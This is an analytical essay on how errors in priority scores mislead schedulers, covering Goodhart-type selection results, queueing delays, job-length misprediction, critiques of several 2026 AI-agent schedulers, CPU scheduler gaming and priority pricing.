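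The strong form appears when the goal is still between 0 and 1 but the error follows a power law, with a density that falls in proportion to *x*^(−*β*). El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that *β* is above 3, so that the variance is finite, and prove that the correlation among the top options becomes negative, roughly in proportion to −*α*^(1/(*β*−1))/*ε*, before it returns to zero. As selection gets stricter, the mean worth rises, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would be with no selection.

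This happens because the larger the power-law error a task needs to pass the cut-off, the further it overshoots on average. An error of at least *x* has an expected value of *x* + *x*/(*β* − 2). Suppose *β* = 4 and the cut-off is 3. A task worth 1 needs an error of at least 2, and if it passes, its score averages 4. A worthless task needs an error of at least 3, and if it passes, its score averages 4.5, so the worthless tasks that pass rank higher on average.

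Worthless tasks are less likely to pass the cut-off than valuable ones, but the difference shrinks as the cut-off rises. At a cut-off of 3, a task worth 1 is about 3.4 times as likely to pass as a worthless one, but at a cut-off of 30 it is only 1.1 times as likely.

If the goal also follows a power law, the result depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail. When extreme worth is more common than extreme error, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top options approaches 1, and the measure gets better as selection gets stricter. When extreme error is more common, the correlation turns negative, but this can require very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it happens only when selecting about one option in four million, which is impossible with a queue of twelve hundred tasks. They have no proof for log-normal errors, which lie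 between the exponential and power-law cases. Their numerical results suggest that the goal may rise, fall and rise again as selection gets stricter, though they caution that these results may not be reliable.

The type of score helps indicate which case applies. Errors on a 1-to-5 severity menu can't exceed 4, so they don't have heavy tails, though many tasks tie for the top score. A complaint count or a model's estimate of the money at stake has no such limit, so a single viral post or misplaced decimal point can put a trivial task at the top of the queue.

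### When the errors depend on the worth

These results assume that the error is independent of a task's true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also built a worst case without that assumption. In it, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is thickest for the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected option falls towards minus infinity, because the worst options are the most likely to have a very large error in their favour.

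El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that gradually changes its user's tastes. The measure underestimated how strongly the user would get hooked, but its correlation with the goal was still 0.8 across 100,000 candidate settings. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. They don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a measure can correlate strongly with the goal overall and still give a top choice that is far from the best.

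Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption for two kinds of distribution. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. The expected goal above a high cut-off *m* is then approximately *m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). If the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal rises without limit as *m* increases, even though the correlation among the top options still goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination *benign*. They define strong Goodhart more narrowly than the earlier paper, as the goal falling to its lowest possible value, so the two papers' labels aren't interchangeable.

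Their condition that *a* exceeds *b* is sufficient but not necessary. The result depends on the sign of *a* + *c*, which can be negative if the errors vary more than true worth does and are negatively correlated with it. Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5. Expected worth then falls by 0.25 for each extra point of score, so the scheduler would do better to start with the lowest scores. This could happen, even without heavy tails, if people exaggerate trivial faults and play down serious ones.

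Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that, for a fixed cut-off score, a negative covariance raises the expected goal and a positive one lowers it. A busy scheduler, however, usually has a fixed capacity instead. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the top tenth of tasks by score have an average goal value of 1.57 when the covariance is zero, 1.52 when it is −0.25 and 1.66 when it is +0.25. Errors that exaggerate the real differences are therefore less of a problem for that scheduler than errors that hide them.

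The second case has an exponential goal and a power-law error that tends to be large only when the goal is small. As the cut-off *m* rises, the expected goal falls to zero in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *b* is now the exponent of the power law. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a huge error is then stronger evidence that the task is worthless. Doubling the cut-off divides the expected goal by 4 if the exponent is 3 and by 16 if it is 5. Thin tails alone therefore don't protect against this loss if the errors favour bad work. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications, which would be needed to tell which of these theorems applies to a given queue.

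### How load changes the loss

The calculations so far assume that tasks below the cut-off never get done. If the system has enough capacity to reach every task eventually, a wrong score only affects the timing of each task, and the loss is the harm caused by delay.

*Scheduling with Predictions and the Price of Misprediction* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) gives the standard formula for average waits in a queue with priority classes and random arrivals. The average wait in a class is proportional to 1/((1 − *A*)(1 − *B*)), where *A* is the load from the classes above it and *B* is *A* plus the class's own load. The table applies the formula to three classes with equal loads, tasks that average one hour, and no preemption. The formula doesn't cover the bottom class in the last row because the load there exceeds the system's capacity.

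| Total load | Average wait, top class | Average wait, middle class | Average wait, bottom class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 0.9 | 1.3 hours | 3.2 hours | 22.5 hours |
| 1.2 | 1.7 hours | 8.3 hours | grows without limit |

An urgent task wrongly put in the bottom class waits less than an hour longer when the load is 0.5, but 21 hours longer when the load is 0.9. At a load of 1.2, the upper two classes take up 80 percent of the system's time, so the system completes only half of the work in the bottom class and the rest piles up. An urgent task mislabelled at that load may be left undone. Waits in the top class stay short, so a designer who checks only that class may not notice the problem.

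Once the system is overloaded, the loss grows with the share of work it has to leave out. In the first example, with equally noisy scores, a system that can do nine tenths of its tasks loses about 0.06 of worth per task served compared with perfect knowledge. The loss is 0.51 if it can do one tenth of them, and 0.78 if it can do one hundredth. A short overload is less serious if a quiet period follows, because the system can catch up, but by then some tasks may have passed their deadlines and lost their value.

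### When the length of a task is also a guess

Smith's rule divides delay cost by length, so errors in the length estimate also change the order. Most of the theory on such errors treats delay cost as equal for all tasks. The aim is then to minimise the average time tasks spend in the system. A scheduler with perfect knowledge would use shortest job first or, with preemption, always serve the task with the least time left.

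Mitzenmacher's *price of misprediction* is the average wait with predicted lengths divided by the average wait with exact ones. In his main example, task lengths are exponentially distributed, and the prediction for a task of length *x* is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean *x*. These predictions are very poor. For a one-hour task, about one in ten is below six minutes and one in twenty is above three hours. For a fixed batch of tasks, the price is still only 4/3, compared with 2 for a scheduler with no information about length, because the predictions only need to put most pairs of tasks in the right order.

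When tasks keep arriving, the delay caused by noisy length estimates depends on the load. At a load of 0.5, the average time in the system is 1.79 with predicted lengths and 1.71 with exact ones, where 1 is the average length of a task. At a load of 0.99, the averages are 29 and 18, compared with 100 for first come, first served. Estimation errors therefore add more delay in a busy system, but using the estimates also saves more time over first come, first served.

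Underestimating a long task usually does more harm than overestimating a short one. Suppose a batch has ninety tasks of six minutes and ten tasks of five hours, and the scheduler runs the tasks it estimates to be short first, in random order within each group. If it misclassifies one long task as short, on average forty-five short tasks each wait five hours longer. The long task starts 4.5 hours sooner, so the total wait rises by about 220 hours. If it misclassifies one short task as long, that task waits behind five long ones on average, which adds 25 hours to its wait. Those five long tasks together wait half an hour less, so the total wait rises by about 25 hours.

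The first mistake does nine times as much harm because there are nine times as many short tasks as long ones. With equal numbers, both mistakes would do the same harm. But in many real queues, most tasks are short and a few are very long. In their survey *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs*, Mitzenmacher and Shahout (2025) conclude that the share of correct predictions is the wrong way to judge a predictor that sorts tasks into short and long. They describe a model with many servers in which using the predictions works better than ignoring them, even though more than half are wrong, because most of the mistakes concern short tasks.

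Preemption should limit the harm by letting short tasks interrupt long ones, but it can fail when a task's length is underestimated. The obvious rule ranks each task by its estimated length minus the time it has already run. Suppose an agent starts a forty-hour task with an estimate of one hour. After an hour, the estimated time left is zero, and then it becomes negative. Any new task has an estimate above zero, so for the remaining thirty-nine hours even a five-minute repair has to wait. An overestimated task never causes this, because it finishes before its estimate runs out.

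Scully, Grosof and Mitzenmacher (2021), in *Uniform Bounds for Scheduling with Job Size Estimates*, prove that this rule can be arbitrarily worse than scheduling with exact lengths, even if every estimate is within a fixed percentage of the truth. The average time a task spends in the system can grow in proportion to the average squared length, which is enormous when a few tasks are very long. Unbiased estimates alone don't prevent this.

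They suggest a small fix called a bounce. If *z* is the estimate and *a* the time a task has run, the task's rank is the smaller of |*z* − *a*| and *z*, and the scheduler runs the task with the lowest rank. The forty-hour task, estimated at one hour, falls to rank zero after running for one hour, climbs back to one hour by the end of the second, and stays there. A new five-minute repair can then interrupt it except when it has run for between 55 and 65 minutes. If every estimate lies between *β* and *α* times the true length, the average time a task spends in the system is at most 3.5 × *α*/*β* times the best possible, and it approaches the best possible as the estimates become exact.

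A simpler rule ranks every task by its original estimate and never updates it. Scully and colleagues prove a stronger limit of 1.5 × *α*/*β* for this rule, although the rule isn't quite optimal when the estimates are perfect. If estimates range from half to twice the true length, *α*/*β* is 4, so this rule's average is guaranteed to be at most 6 times the best possible, compared with 14 times for the previous rule. These are worst-case limits, and typical performance may be much better. They also assume one server, random arrivals, free preemption and a load below 1. If there is no limit on how wrong the estimates can be, no rule can stay within a fixed factor of the optimum.

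It is less certain how well this carries over to real queues. Mitzenmacher and Shahout note that it isn't clear how to model prediction errors realistically, and that most studies ignore the time and computation predictions require. If the same machine makes the predictions and does the work, each prediction takes time from the tasks, and under heavy load this alone can push the system past its capacity. One way to save time is to make a quick guess of "short" or "long" for every task, and a careful estimate only for those guessed to be long.

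When delay costs differ too, a single score combines errors in estimated duration and delay cost. A forty-hour task with a delay cost of 40 an hour should score 1 under Smith's rule. If the agent thinks the task will take one hour, it scores 40, the same as if its delay cost had been overstated by a factor of forty. The agent could discover the first mistake by updating its estimate as the task overruns, but it can't tell from how long the task takes whether the delay cost was right.

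## What do the schedulers of today's AI agents rank by, and when would those scores mislead?

Smith's rule requires the delay cost and length of every task, and AI agents rarely have good figures for either. Agent schedulers published in 2026 instead rank tasks by quantities that are easier to get, such as a label from a language model, the subject of a customer's ticket, the time a task has waited or run, or a guess at how much text it will take. Tests of these schedulers mostly measured speed. Several ran in simulation, and none compared the scores with what the work was worth in a deployed queue. The best way to predict where the scores would mislead is therefore to examine the rules themselves.

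Many agents have no written rule for choosing what to do next. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 use a loop in which a language model reads the history so far and picks the next step. The policy behind that choice exists only as the model's output, so nobody can inspect it as they could a written formula, by putting numbers in and seeing the result. Wei covers the steps of a single task, but an orchestrator that chooses among waiting tasks in the same way is just as hard to check.

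### SAP's Task Manager

*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) describes the Task Manager, a scheduler built at the business software company SAP. It is meant to let a company's agents respond to events as they happen, so that a serious factory fault doesn't wait behind routine work. Events arrive from sensors, users and timers without a priority. A language model reads each event, decides whether it needs a new task or belongs to an existing one, and labels the task low, medium or high priority. The model's instructions describe low as information and routine maintenance, medium as the default, and high as "important events requiring timely attention".

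The scheduler then runs the task with the highest score:

score = base × (1 + 0.1 × max(0, age / mean age − 1)) + 0.5 × (steps done / steps in the plan)

The base is 1 for low priority, 2 for medium and 3 for high. The mean age is the average age of the tasks in the backlog. For example, a medium-priority task that is twice the mean age and has finished one of its four steps scores 2 × 1.1 + 0.125 = 2.325. A higher-ranked task can interrupt a running one only at set points, such as after a call to another agent returns.

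Dhanyamraju and colleagues tested the system on 208 simulated scenarios with 393 events, in which language models played the company's specialist agents. They used two orchestrators. ReAct decides its next step after each result, while DAG Plan & Execute draws up a whole plan first. The table gives the average time high-priority events spent in the queue.

| Orchestrator | Agents available | First come, first served | Task Manager | Reduction |
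|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | under 10 | 21 s | 15 s | 29% |
| ReAct | 20 to 80 | 79 s | 68 s | 14% |
| ReAct | 200 | 107 s | 56 s | 48% |
| DAG Plan & Execute | under 10 | 108 s | 42 s | 61% |
| DAG Plan & Execute | 20 to 80 | 323 s | 81 s | 75% |
| DAG Plan & Execute | 200 | 305 s | 79 s | 74% |

Urgent events waited less in every setting, so the labels were good enough to move many of them forward. But all the tests used a single orchestration worker, so serving one event sooner means serving another later unless merging related events saves a lot of work. Dhanyamraju and colleagues report no queue times for low or medium events. They also had a reference priority for each event but don't report how often the model's label matched it. Even a perfect match would only show agreement with the people who wrote the scenarios, since their priorities were labels too.

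The paper describes the design as a minimal layer rather than a new scheduling algorithm, and says it wasn't tested for optimality. A company can change the weights while the system is running, but the tests kept the settings fixed. The simulated agents also answer faster than real ones, so the measured waiting times are useful only for comparing the two schedulers.

### What a label leaves out

A scheduler with only three priority levels can't rank two emergencies that both get the top label. In one of SAP's scenarios, a factory's main air compressor fails while the agents are planning maintenance for nine steam turbines, and the nitrogen supply will fail in 18 minutes. The label is enough to put the compressor first in this case, because the other events are all low or medium priority.

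Suppose instead that the agents had finished one of the two steps in a dispute with an important supplier, which the model had also labelled high. The dispute scores 3.25 because it is half done, and the compressor scores 3 because nobody has started on it. The compressor waits, and if the dispute's second step takes longer than 18 minutes, the factory loses its nitrogen. This extremal failure happens because the severity menu stops too low. The score also leaves out deadlines, and a sender may be able to get a higher label by wording an event as urgent.

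*Orla* (Shahout, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler label to demonstrate its library for running multi-agent systems. A small language model sorts customer support tickets by category. The reply to a billing or technical ticket gets a priority of 8, and any other reply gets 5. The goal is to answer urgent tickets first, and the proxy for urgency is the ticket's category. A request for a copy of last year's invoice therefore goes ahead of a general enquiry from somebody who has to change an order by noon.

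The scheduler only checks which priority is larger, so 6 and 5 would give the same order as 8 and 5. Priorities in the example also don't rise with waiting time, so general enquiries could wait indefinitely if billing and technical tickets kept the larger model busy. Developers can replace the rule, and Shahout and colleagues offer it only as an illustration. They measured how the library chooses a model for each step and reuses the model's memory between steps, so their results don't show whether the priorities help customers.

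### Does waiting ever lift a low-priority task?

Dhanyamraju and colleagues say their age bonus prevents starvation. In their example, a low-priority task that has waited twice the mean age gets a 10 percent boost, which they say ensures that it eventually rises in the queue. But the boost only raises its score from 1 to 1.1, and a new medium-priority task scores 2. The low-priority task would have to wait longer to overtake it. Their formula can be used to calculate how much longer, though the paper doesn't do this.

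An unstarted low task needs a bonus of 1 to reach a score of 2, so its age has to be 11 times the mean. To match a new high task, its age has to be 21 times the mean.

In a small backlog, no task can be that old compared with the average. The oldest of *n* tasks is at most *n* times as old as the mean, because *n* times the mean is the sum of all the ages, including its own. In a backlog of ten, a low task can't score more than 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, even after a year. With fewer than 11 tasks waiting, an unstarted low task's score never reaches that of a new medium one, so it runs only when no medium or high task is waiting.

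A larger backlog helps an old task if it is the only old one. Suppose twenty tasks are waiting, and nineteen of them have an average age of an hour. The other task, labelled low, reaches the same score as a new medium task after about 23 hours. But if a backlog of forty contains five equally old low tasks, each of them raises the mean age, so none can be more than eight times as old as the mean, and their scores stay below 1.7.

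The bonus is weakest when no low-priority work gets done. If low-priority tasks arrive at a steady rate, their ages are then spread evenly between zero and the age of the oldest, so the mean is half the oldest task's age. When these tasks make up nearly all of the backlog, the oldest scores about 1.1, whether the backlog has been growing for a day or a year. Under a rule that adds a fixed number of points per hour, its score would keep rising.

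This matters little at low load, but the age bonus fails when more important work takes up all the time, which is the situation it is meant for. SAP's weights are adjustable, and raising the age weight from 0.1 to 1 would let a low-priority task tie with a new medium-priority one once it reached twice the mean age.

*AgentRM* (She, 2026) describes a resource manager for agents, modelled on operating systems. Its stated goal is to keep total response time low, with more weight on some requests than others. It has three queues, for messages from users, work that agents hand to other agents, and background jobs. Tasks start in the top queue and move down as they use up time and resources, but the system periodically moves long-running tasks back up. The paper's simulations count starved requests. In a test with 280 requests and a heavy load, first come, first served starved 274 and AgentRM starved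 none, but 269 requests still lagged by more than 30 seconds under AgentRM, compared with 277 under first come, first served.

It is also unclear how much of AgentRM's advantage comes from the order of the tasks. The system retries or ends requests that have hung for more than 30 seconds. In a small test with 27 requests, one hung request blocked a slot for 80 seconds under the other schedulers. With first come, first served, 95 percent of requests finished within 70 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for AgentRM. The figure was also 70 seconds for an ordinary priority queue, which ranks tasks but doesn't clear hung ones.

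When 30 requests arrived within three seconds, AgentRM took 47 seconds by the same measure, compared with 50 for first come, first served and 45 for taking turns. Clearing hung requests probably accounts for most of the improvement in the other tests.

### Time used and steps completed

AgentRM lowers a task's rank as the task uses more time, while SAP's formula raises it as the task completes more steps. If an agent has spent six hours on a job and finished six of its twelve steps, the job would move down in AgentRM and up in SAP.

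Neither how long a task has run nor how much progress it has made measures how much harm a delay would do, though there is a reasonable argument for using each. Most tasks are short, so one that has already run for a long time probably has a long way to go. Moving it down approximates shortest job first without any estimate of length. Dhanyamraju and colleagues added the progress term to reduce switching, because an agent that drops a half-finished job has to work out where it left off when it returns.

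Demotion can do worse than shortest job first on the three tasks from the earlier table, which have delay costs of 40, 3 and 1 an hour. Suppose the scheduler starts with A, the five-hour task, and moves any task down after an hour. A runs for one hour, B and C then take an hour each, and A finishes at hour 7. The total delay cost is 280 + 6 + 3 = 289, compared with 225 for Smith's rule and 285 for shortest job first. The first hour spent on A delays B and C without making A finish any earlier. A periodic boost would help only if it came before B and C were done. She's goal includes a weight for each request, which could be set to 40 for A, but the algorithm picks the next task only by its queue.

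SAP's progress term favours tasks with short plans. Each completed step adds 0.25 to the score of a two-step task but only 0.05 to that of a ten-step task. A two-step task with one step done therefore gets 0.25 and ranks ahead of an otherwise equal ten-step task with four steps done, which gets 0.20. This order is sensible if all steps take equally long, because the first task has one step left and the second has six.

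Steps can differ in length, though. Suppose the two-step task has three-hour steps and the ten-step task has ten-minute steps. The scheduler picks the task with three hours left, whereas Smith's rule would pick the one with an hour left if their delay costs were equal. The number of steps depends on how finely the planner, also a language model, divides the work. If it split the two-step task into six one-hour steps, the task's share of progress at the halfway point would be the same, but it would gain points after the first hour instead of the third.

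The progress term is too small to override the labels. A task labelled low with nineteen of its twenty steps done scores 1.475, so a new task labelled medium still outranks it. This limits the damage the progress term can do, but it also means an agent may set aside a job that needs only a few more minutes.

### Can a model estimate the length of its own work?

The Task Manager's score has no term for length, but the scheduler in *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) does use length. It manages requests from several coding agents that share one account with a model provider. It ranks tasks by class (critical, high, normal or low), then by estimated number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), then by arrival time. Within a class, this is shortest job first, which doesn't account for the harm done by delaying a task.

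HiveMind is designed mainly to stop agents from crashing when they overload the provider, and Agyemang and colleagues mostly measured how many agents survived. When they switched off parts of the system in a test with eleven agents, automatic retries mattered most, since seven agents failed without them. They didn't test the system without its priority queue, so the queue's contribution is unknown.

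Ranking by token use also assumes that someone can estimate it. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SquidAgent* with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 59 subtasks from nine projects, including a survival game, an online shop and a linear algebra tutorial. For each subtask, the model made five predictions of how many tokens it would write and five of how long it would take. The rank correlation between the median predictions and the actual results was 0.77 for tokens but only 0.16 for time. Lin and colleagues attribute the poor time estimates to the model's habit of answering in terms of how long a human engineer would need.

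If the predictions and outcomes are roughly log-normal, these correlations mean that the model correctly orders nearly 80 percent of pairs of subtasks by token use, but only about 55 percent by time. A scheduler that ranked tasks by agents' estimates of how many hours they will take would therefore order them almost at random.

SquidAgent uses its estimates to decide whether a group of subtasks should run in sequence or in parallel across several agents, not to order a queue. Running in parallel saves time, but the agents must first agree on conventions such as names and formats, which takes tokens. The system adds the tokens for the largest subtask to those for the conventions, divides the total tokens for the subtasks by that sum, and runs the group in parallel if the result is above 1.9. For example, four subtasks of 3,000 tokens with 1,000 tokens of conventions give 12,000/4,000 = 3,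 so they run in parallel. If the subtasks are closely linked and need 4,000 tokens of conventions, the result is about 1.7, so they run in sequence.

The threshold is above 1 because the estimates are noisy. Lin and colleagues chose 1.9 after trying different values on one of the nine projects, a mathematics reference with closely linked appendices. The appendices ran at 45 to 51 words a second in sequence, compared with 34 to 41 in parallel.

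They also tested the rule's own contribution. On four projects, the full system produced 42.9 words a second, compared with 29.1 when it ran every group in parallel regardless of the estimates. Words per second is a poor measure of useful work on its own, but Lin and colleagues also checked quality by having another model answer 21 to 37 yes-or-no questions about each project. SquidAgent scored 98.2 percent across the nine projects, and a single agent scored 97.1. This is better evidence than the other designs have for their scores, although it doesn't concern the choice of which task to do first.

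Ranking tasks by predicted tokens still has two problems. The correlation of 0.77 is between predicted and actual tokens, so it doesn't show how well predicted tokens track time. Lin and colleagues also point out that tokens don't capture the time an agent spends waiting for tools. A full set of software tests may take forty minutes to run but only a hundred tokens to report. Shortest job first by tokens would start the tests before a two-minute summary of 3,000 tokens, and if the agent has to wait for the tests, so does the summary. Shahout and colleagues note that a developer could add shortest job first to Orla in fewer than twenty lines of code, using prompt length as the proxy for job length. But a short prompt can start a long job, such as finding out why a server is slow.

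### Why Heddle runs the longest task first

*HEDDLE* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also predicts how long each task will take, but gives priority to the longest. It is a system for training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a large batch of tasks, using tools over many steps, and the training program then uses the results to adjust the model. Usually, the adjustment can't begin until the last attempt in the batch is finished.

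If twenty customers are waiting for twenty repairs, each repair is useful as soon as it is done, so it makes sense to finish the short ones early. But when a training program is waiting for a whole batch of attempts, finishing one attempt early doesn't help, because the program still has to wait for the last one to end.

On a single machine that does one task at a time, the order wouldn't affect when the last task finishes, because the total work stays the same, but with several machines it can. Suppose two machines have to run four one-hour attempts and one four-hour attempt.

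| Order | Hours at which the attempts finish | Whole batch finished | Average finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 1, 1, 2, 2, 6 | 6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Longest first | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 4 hours | 2.8 hours |

If the scheduler runs the shortest attempts first, the long attempt starts at hour 2 and the other machine sits idle for the four hours it runs. If the long attempt starts immediately, the other machine can run all the short ones in the meantime. The batch then finishes two hours sooner, although the average attempt finishes later.

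Longest first is a good rule of thumb for this goal, but it doesn't always give the best schedule. If two machines have to run attempts of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 hours, longest first finishes the batch in 7 hours. Running both three-hour attempts on one machine and the three two-hour attempts on the other would take 6.

In real training, attempts vary widely in length. Zhang and colleagues found that the slowest attempt in a batch took more than four times as long as the median. Existing systems made this worse by sending an attempt to the back of the queue after every step, so attempts with many steps waited many times. Lengths are also hard to predict beforehand, since two attempts at the same problem can differ greatly if one fails an early test and has to keep fixing its code. Heddle therefore uses a small language model to predict the remaining length again after each step, and lets attempts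 with longer predicted lengths interrupt shorter ones.

Updating the predictions matters because underestimating a long task does much more harm than overestimating a short one. In the example with two machines, if the scheduler mistakes the four-hour attempt for the shortest, that attempt may not start until hour 2, and the batch may not finish until hour 6. If it mistakes a one-hour attempt for the longest, the batch still finishes after 4 hours. Underestimating a long task is also the worse error under shortest job first, but here the harm comes from starting the task too late.

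Zhang and colleagues ran Heddle on 64 graphics processors with coding, web search and mathematics tasks. It produced 1.1 to 2.5 times as many tokens per second as the systems they compared it with. These gains are for the whole system, which also chooses which machine handles each attempt and gives long attempts more processors. Tokens per second is a fairly safe proxy here because all the systems processed the same kind of batch, and a batch with a given number of tokens finishes sooner at a higher rate.

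Heddle gives priority to the attempts it predicts will be longest, including one where an agent keeps repeating the same failed repair. That is correct as long as the training program has to wait for every attempt before it can continue. If the program could drop the slowest attempts and carry on, Heddle would be giving its best machines to attempts the program didn't need to wait for.

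## Who can raise a task's priority without making it more valuable?

Heddle ranks training attempts by a prediction that nobody has much reason to distort. In most queues, though, whoever has a task waiting wants it done sooner, and raising its score is often easier than making it more valuable. A programmer can write a program so that the scheduler undercounts the program's processor time, and anyone who files a ticket can call it urgent. If a system keeps its own scores, one of its parts may change them without anyone intending it.

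### The program being scheduled

An operating system should respond at once when somebody types, even if a long computation is also running. It usually has no direct information about which programs a person is waiting for, so it infers this from how each program uses the processor. A text editor runs for a few thousandths of a second after each keystroke and then waits for the next one, while a weather simulation runs for as long as it can.

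A *multilevel feedback queue* uses this difference to set priority. Each program gets an allotment of processor time. A program that uses up its allotment drops to a lower level, while one that stops early to wait for something stays at its level or moves up. Programs on the same level take turns. *Secretly Monopolizing the CPU Without Superuser Privileges* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) found some version of this design in every general-purpose operating system of the time. AgentRM uses a multilevel feedback queue for AI agents.

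The goal is a quick response for the programs people are waiting for, and the proxy is low processor use. A crude version of the rule is easy to exploit. Suppose a program drops a level after using its allotment of 10 milliseconds, but the scheduler restarts the count whenever the program pauses. A programmer could make a simulation pause for 1 millisecond after every 9, which would keep it on the top level while it took 90 percent of the processor. The fix is to count total use across pauses. The simulation then reaches 10 milliseconds early in its second burst and drops a level like any other long computation.

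This repair depends on an accurate count of processor time, which many operating systems didn't have. They estimated it by sampling. Every few milliseconds a clock interrupted whatever program was running, and the system counted the whole interval as that program's use. The errors roughly cancel out if a program's timing is unrelated to the clock. But if a program runs only between interrupts, the system attributes its time to another program. The first program then appears to use no processor time, which gives it a very high priority.

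Tsafrir and colleagues tested this with a program designed to take 80 percent of the processor from an ordinary competing program. Of the seven combinations of operating system and scheduler they examined, only Mac OS X was immune. Its immunity was accidental, because it had no regular clock interrupt and so couldn't measure processor use by sampling. The method didn't require administrator rights. They also used it to take over their department's shared computer cluster.

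Better measurement alone didn't solve the problem. Solaris already kept exact records of processor use, but its scheduler used the sampled figures. Tsafrir and colleagues added exact accounting to version 2.6 of Linux, and the cheating program still got 80 percent of the processor's time. That version's scheduler let programs it classed as interactive keep running after they had used up their allotment. It identified them by how much time they spent paused compared with running, and the cheating program paused constantly. The safeguard against starvation didn't help either, because the competing program always got a little time.

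Removing the exception worked. In each period of 200 milliseconds, the cheating program used up its 100 milliseconds within the first 125, and the other then caught up. Switching between programs took about 5 percent longer, but the two programs together got as much done as before.

However, the exception was meant to help programs such as games and film players, which use a lot of processor time while somebody is watching. Strictly counting that time against them pushes them down the queue. Tsafrir and colleagues argue that no rule based on processor use can solve this problem, because some interactive programs use the processor in exactly the same pattern as programs nobody is waiting for. They suggest monitoring how programs interact with the devices people use, which is a closer measure of whether somebody is waiting. A program could still raise its priority by updating the screen for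 no reason, but the updates would be visible.

Undercounts can also happen without a dishonest programmer. The designers of FreeBSD, another operating system, noticed that programs driven by timers often start just after a clock interrupt, so sampling at each interrupt misses much of their work. Tsafrir and colleagues warn about any accounting done at predictable times, such as a storage system that charges users according to a daily snapshot of their files. An orchestrator that checked its agents' use of computing time once a minute would have the same weakness. An orchestrator would also have to add up a job's use across all the agents that work on it. Otherwise a long job could stay near the top of the queue if its agents passed the remaining steps to new ones.

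Even a published flaw may go unfixed if nobody thinks it is worth fixing. Red Hat, a Linux distributor, closed its case on this flaw in December 2010 with the status "WONTFIX" (*CVE-2007-3719 kernel*, 2007).

### Whoever submits the work

It makes sense to ask the people who file tasks how urgent each task is, because they often have better information than the scheduler. But if they can label a task "high" without giving anything up, they have every reason to do so.

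Suppose tasks arrive at random at a load of 0.9 and take an hour on average, with exponentially distributed lengths. Half of them have a delay cost of 9 an hour and the other half a delay cost of 1. The earlier formula for waits in priority classes gives these averages:

| What people report | Wait, costly tasks | Wait, cheap tasks | Cost of waiting per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1.6 hours | 16.4 hours | 15.5 |
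| Always "high" | 9 hours | 9 hours | 45 |

If all other owners report honestly, the owner of a task that loses little by waiting can cut its wait from 16.4 hours to 1.6 by reporting "high". Once everybody does this, the label no longer separates the tasks, and the loss from waiting nearly triples. If one owner then went back to reporting "low", that task would wait 90 hours on average, because nearly every new arrival would go ahead of it.

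Economists usually propose charging for priority. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Priority Queuing Problems*, Dolan (1978) proved that users do best by reporting their true delay costs if the price of priority equals the delay cost they impose on others.

For example, suppose job X takes two hours and has a delay cost of 10 an hour, while job Y takes one hour and has a delay cost of 4 an hour. Smith's rule gives them scores of 5 and 4, so X should go first. The scheduler has the job lengths but relies on the owners to report the delay costs. It ranks the jobs using those reports and charges the owner of the first job for the other job's wait.

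If both owners tell the truth, X goes first and its owner pays 4 × 2 = 8 for Y's two-hour wait, which is less than the 10 it would have cost to wait an hour for Y. If Y's owner instead claims a delay cost of 6, Y scores 6 and goes first. This saves its owner 8 in waiting costs, but the charge for delaying X is 10. Understating a delay cost doesn't help either. If X's owner claimed 7, X would score 3.5 and go second, so the owner would save the charge of 8 but lose 10 by waiting.

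In general, an owner wants to go first when waiting would cost more than the charge. This is the same comparison as in the proof of Smith's rule, so the charge makes each owner prefer the order that is best for both jobs together.

The payment has to go to whoever runs the queue. If Y's owner received it, they could report a delay cost of 4.9, remain second and collect 9.8 instead of 8. The charge must also depend on the job's actual length, because otherwise Y's owner could claim that the job takes half an hour, which would raise its score to 8 and reduce the charge for going first to 5.

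*Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue* (Mendelson and Whang, 1990) extended priority pricing to a queue with random arrivals and several classes of users. Each class has its own delay cost, average task length and demand for the service. The price for a class depends on how much an extra task of that class would lengthen each class's wait. It is the sum of these increases, each multiplied by the delay cost and arrival rate of the class that waits longer.

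In the queue from the table, with honest reports, this gives a price of about 115 for a task marked "high" and 89 for one marked "low". Choosing "high" costs 25 more and saves 14.7 hours of waiting. That time is worth 14.7 to the owner of a task with a low delay cost and 133 to the owner of one with a high delay cost, so both choose the honest label. Even the lower price is large, because the system is busy and a task at the back of the queue still delays many others, so someone whose task is worth only 50 will not submit it. In Mendelson and Whang's model, the right prices lead users to choose the amount and order of work that maximise total net value.

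If tasks in different classes have different average lengths, the price also has to depend on the time *t* that a task takes. Mendelson and Whang derived a charge of the form *At* + *Bt*², where *A* depends on the class the user declares and *B* is the same for everyone. The squared term appears because a longer task makes more people wait and makes each of them wait longer.

These results assume one server and delay costs that grow steadily with time. Users must know their own delay costs, and each user must be too small to affect the average waits. To set the prices, the operator needs to know the delay costs and demand of each class, but not which class a particular user belongs to.

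A more basic objection to pricing priority is that people's budgets differ. A charity whose website is down may suffer more from a delay than a bank that wants a new report, but the bank can pay more. If the designer's goal is to prevent harm, ranking tasks by what their owners will pay is another proxy.

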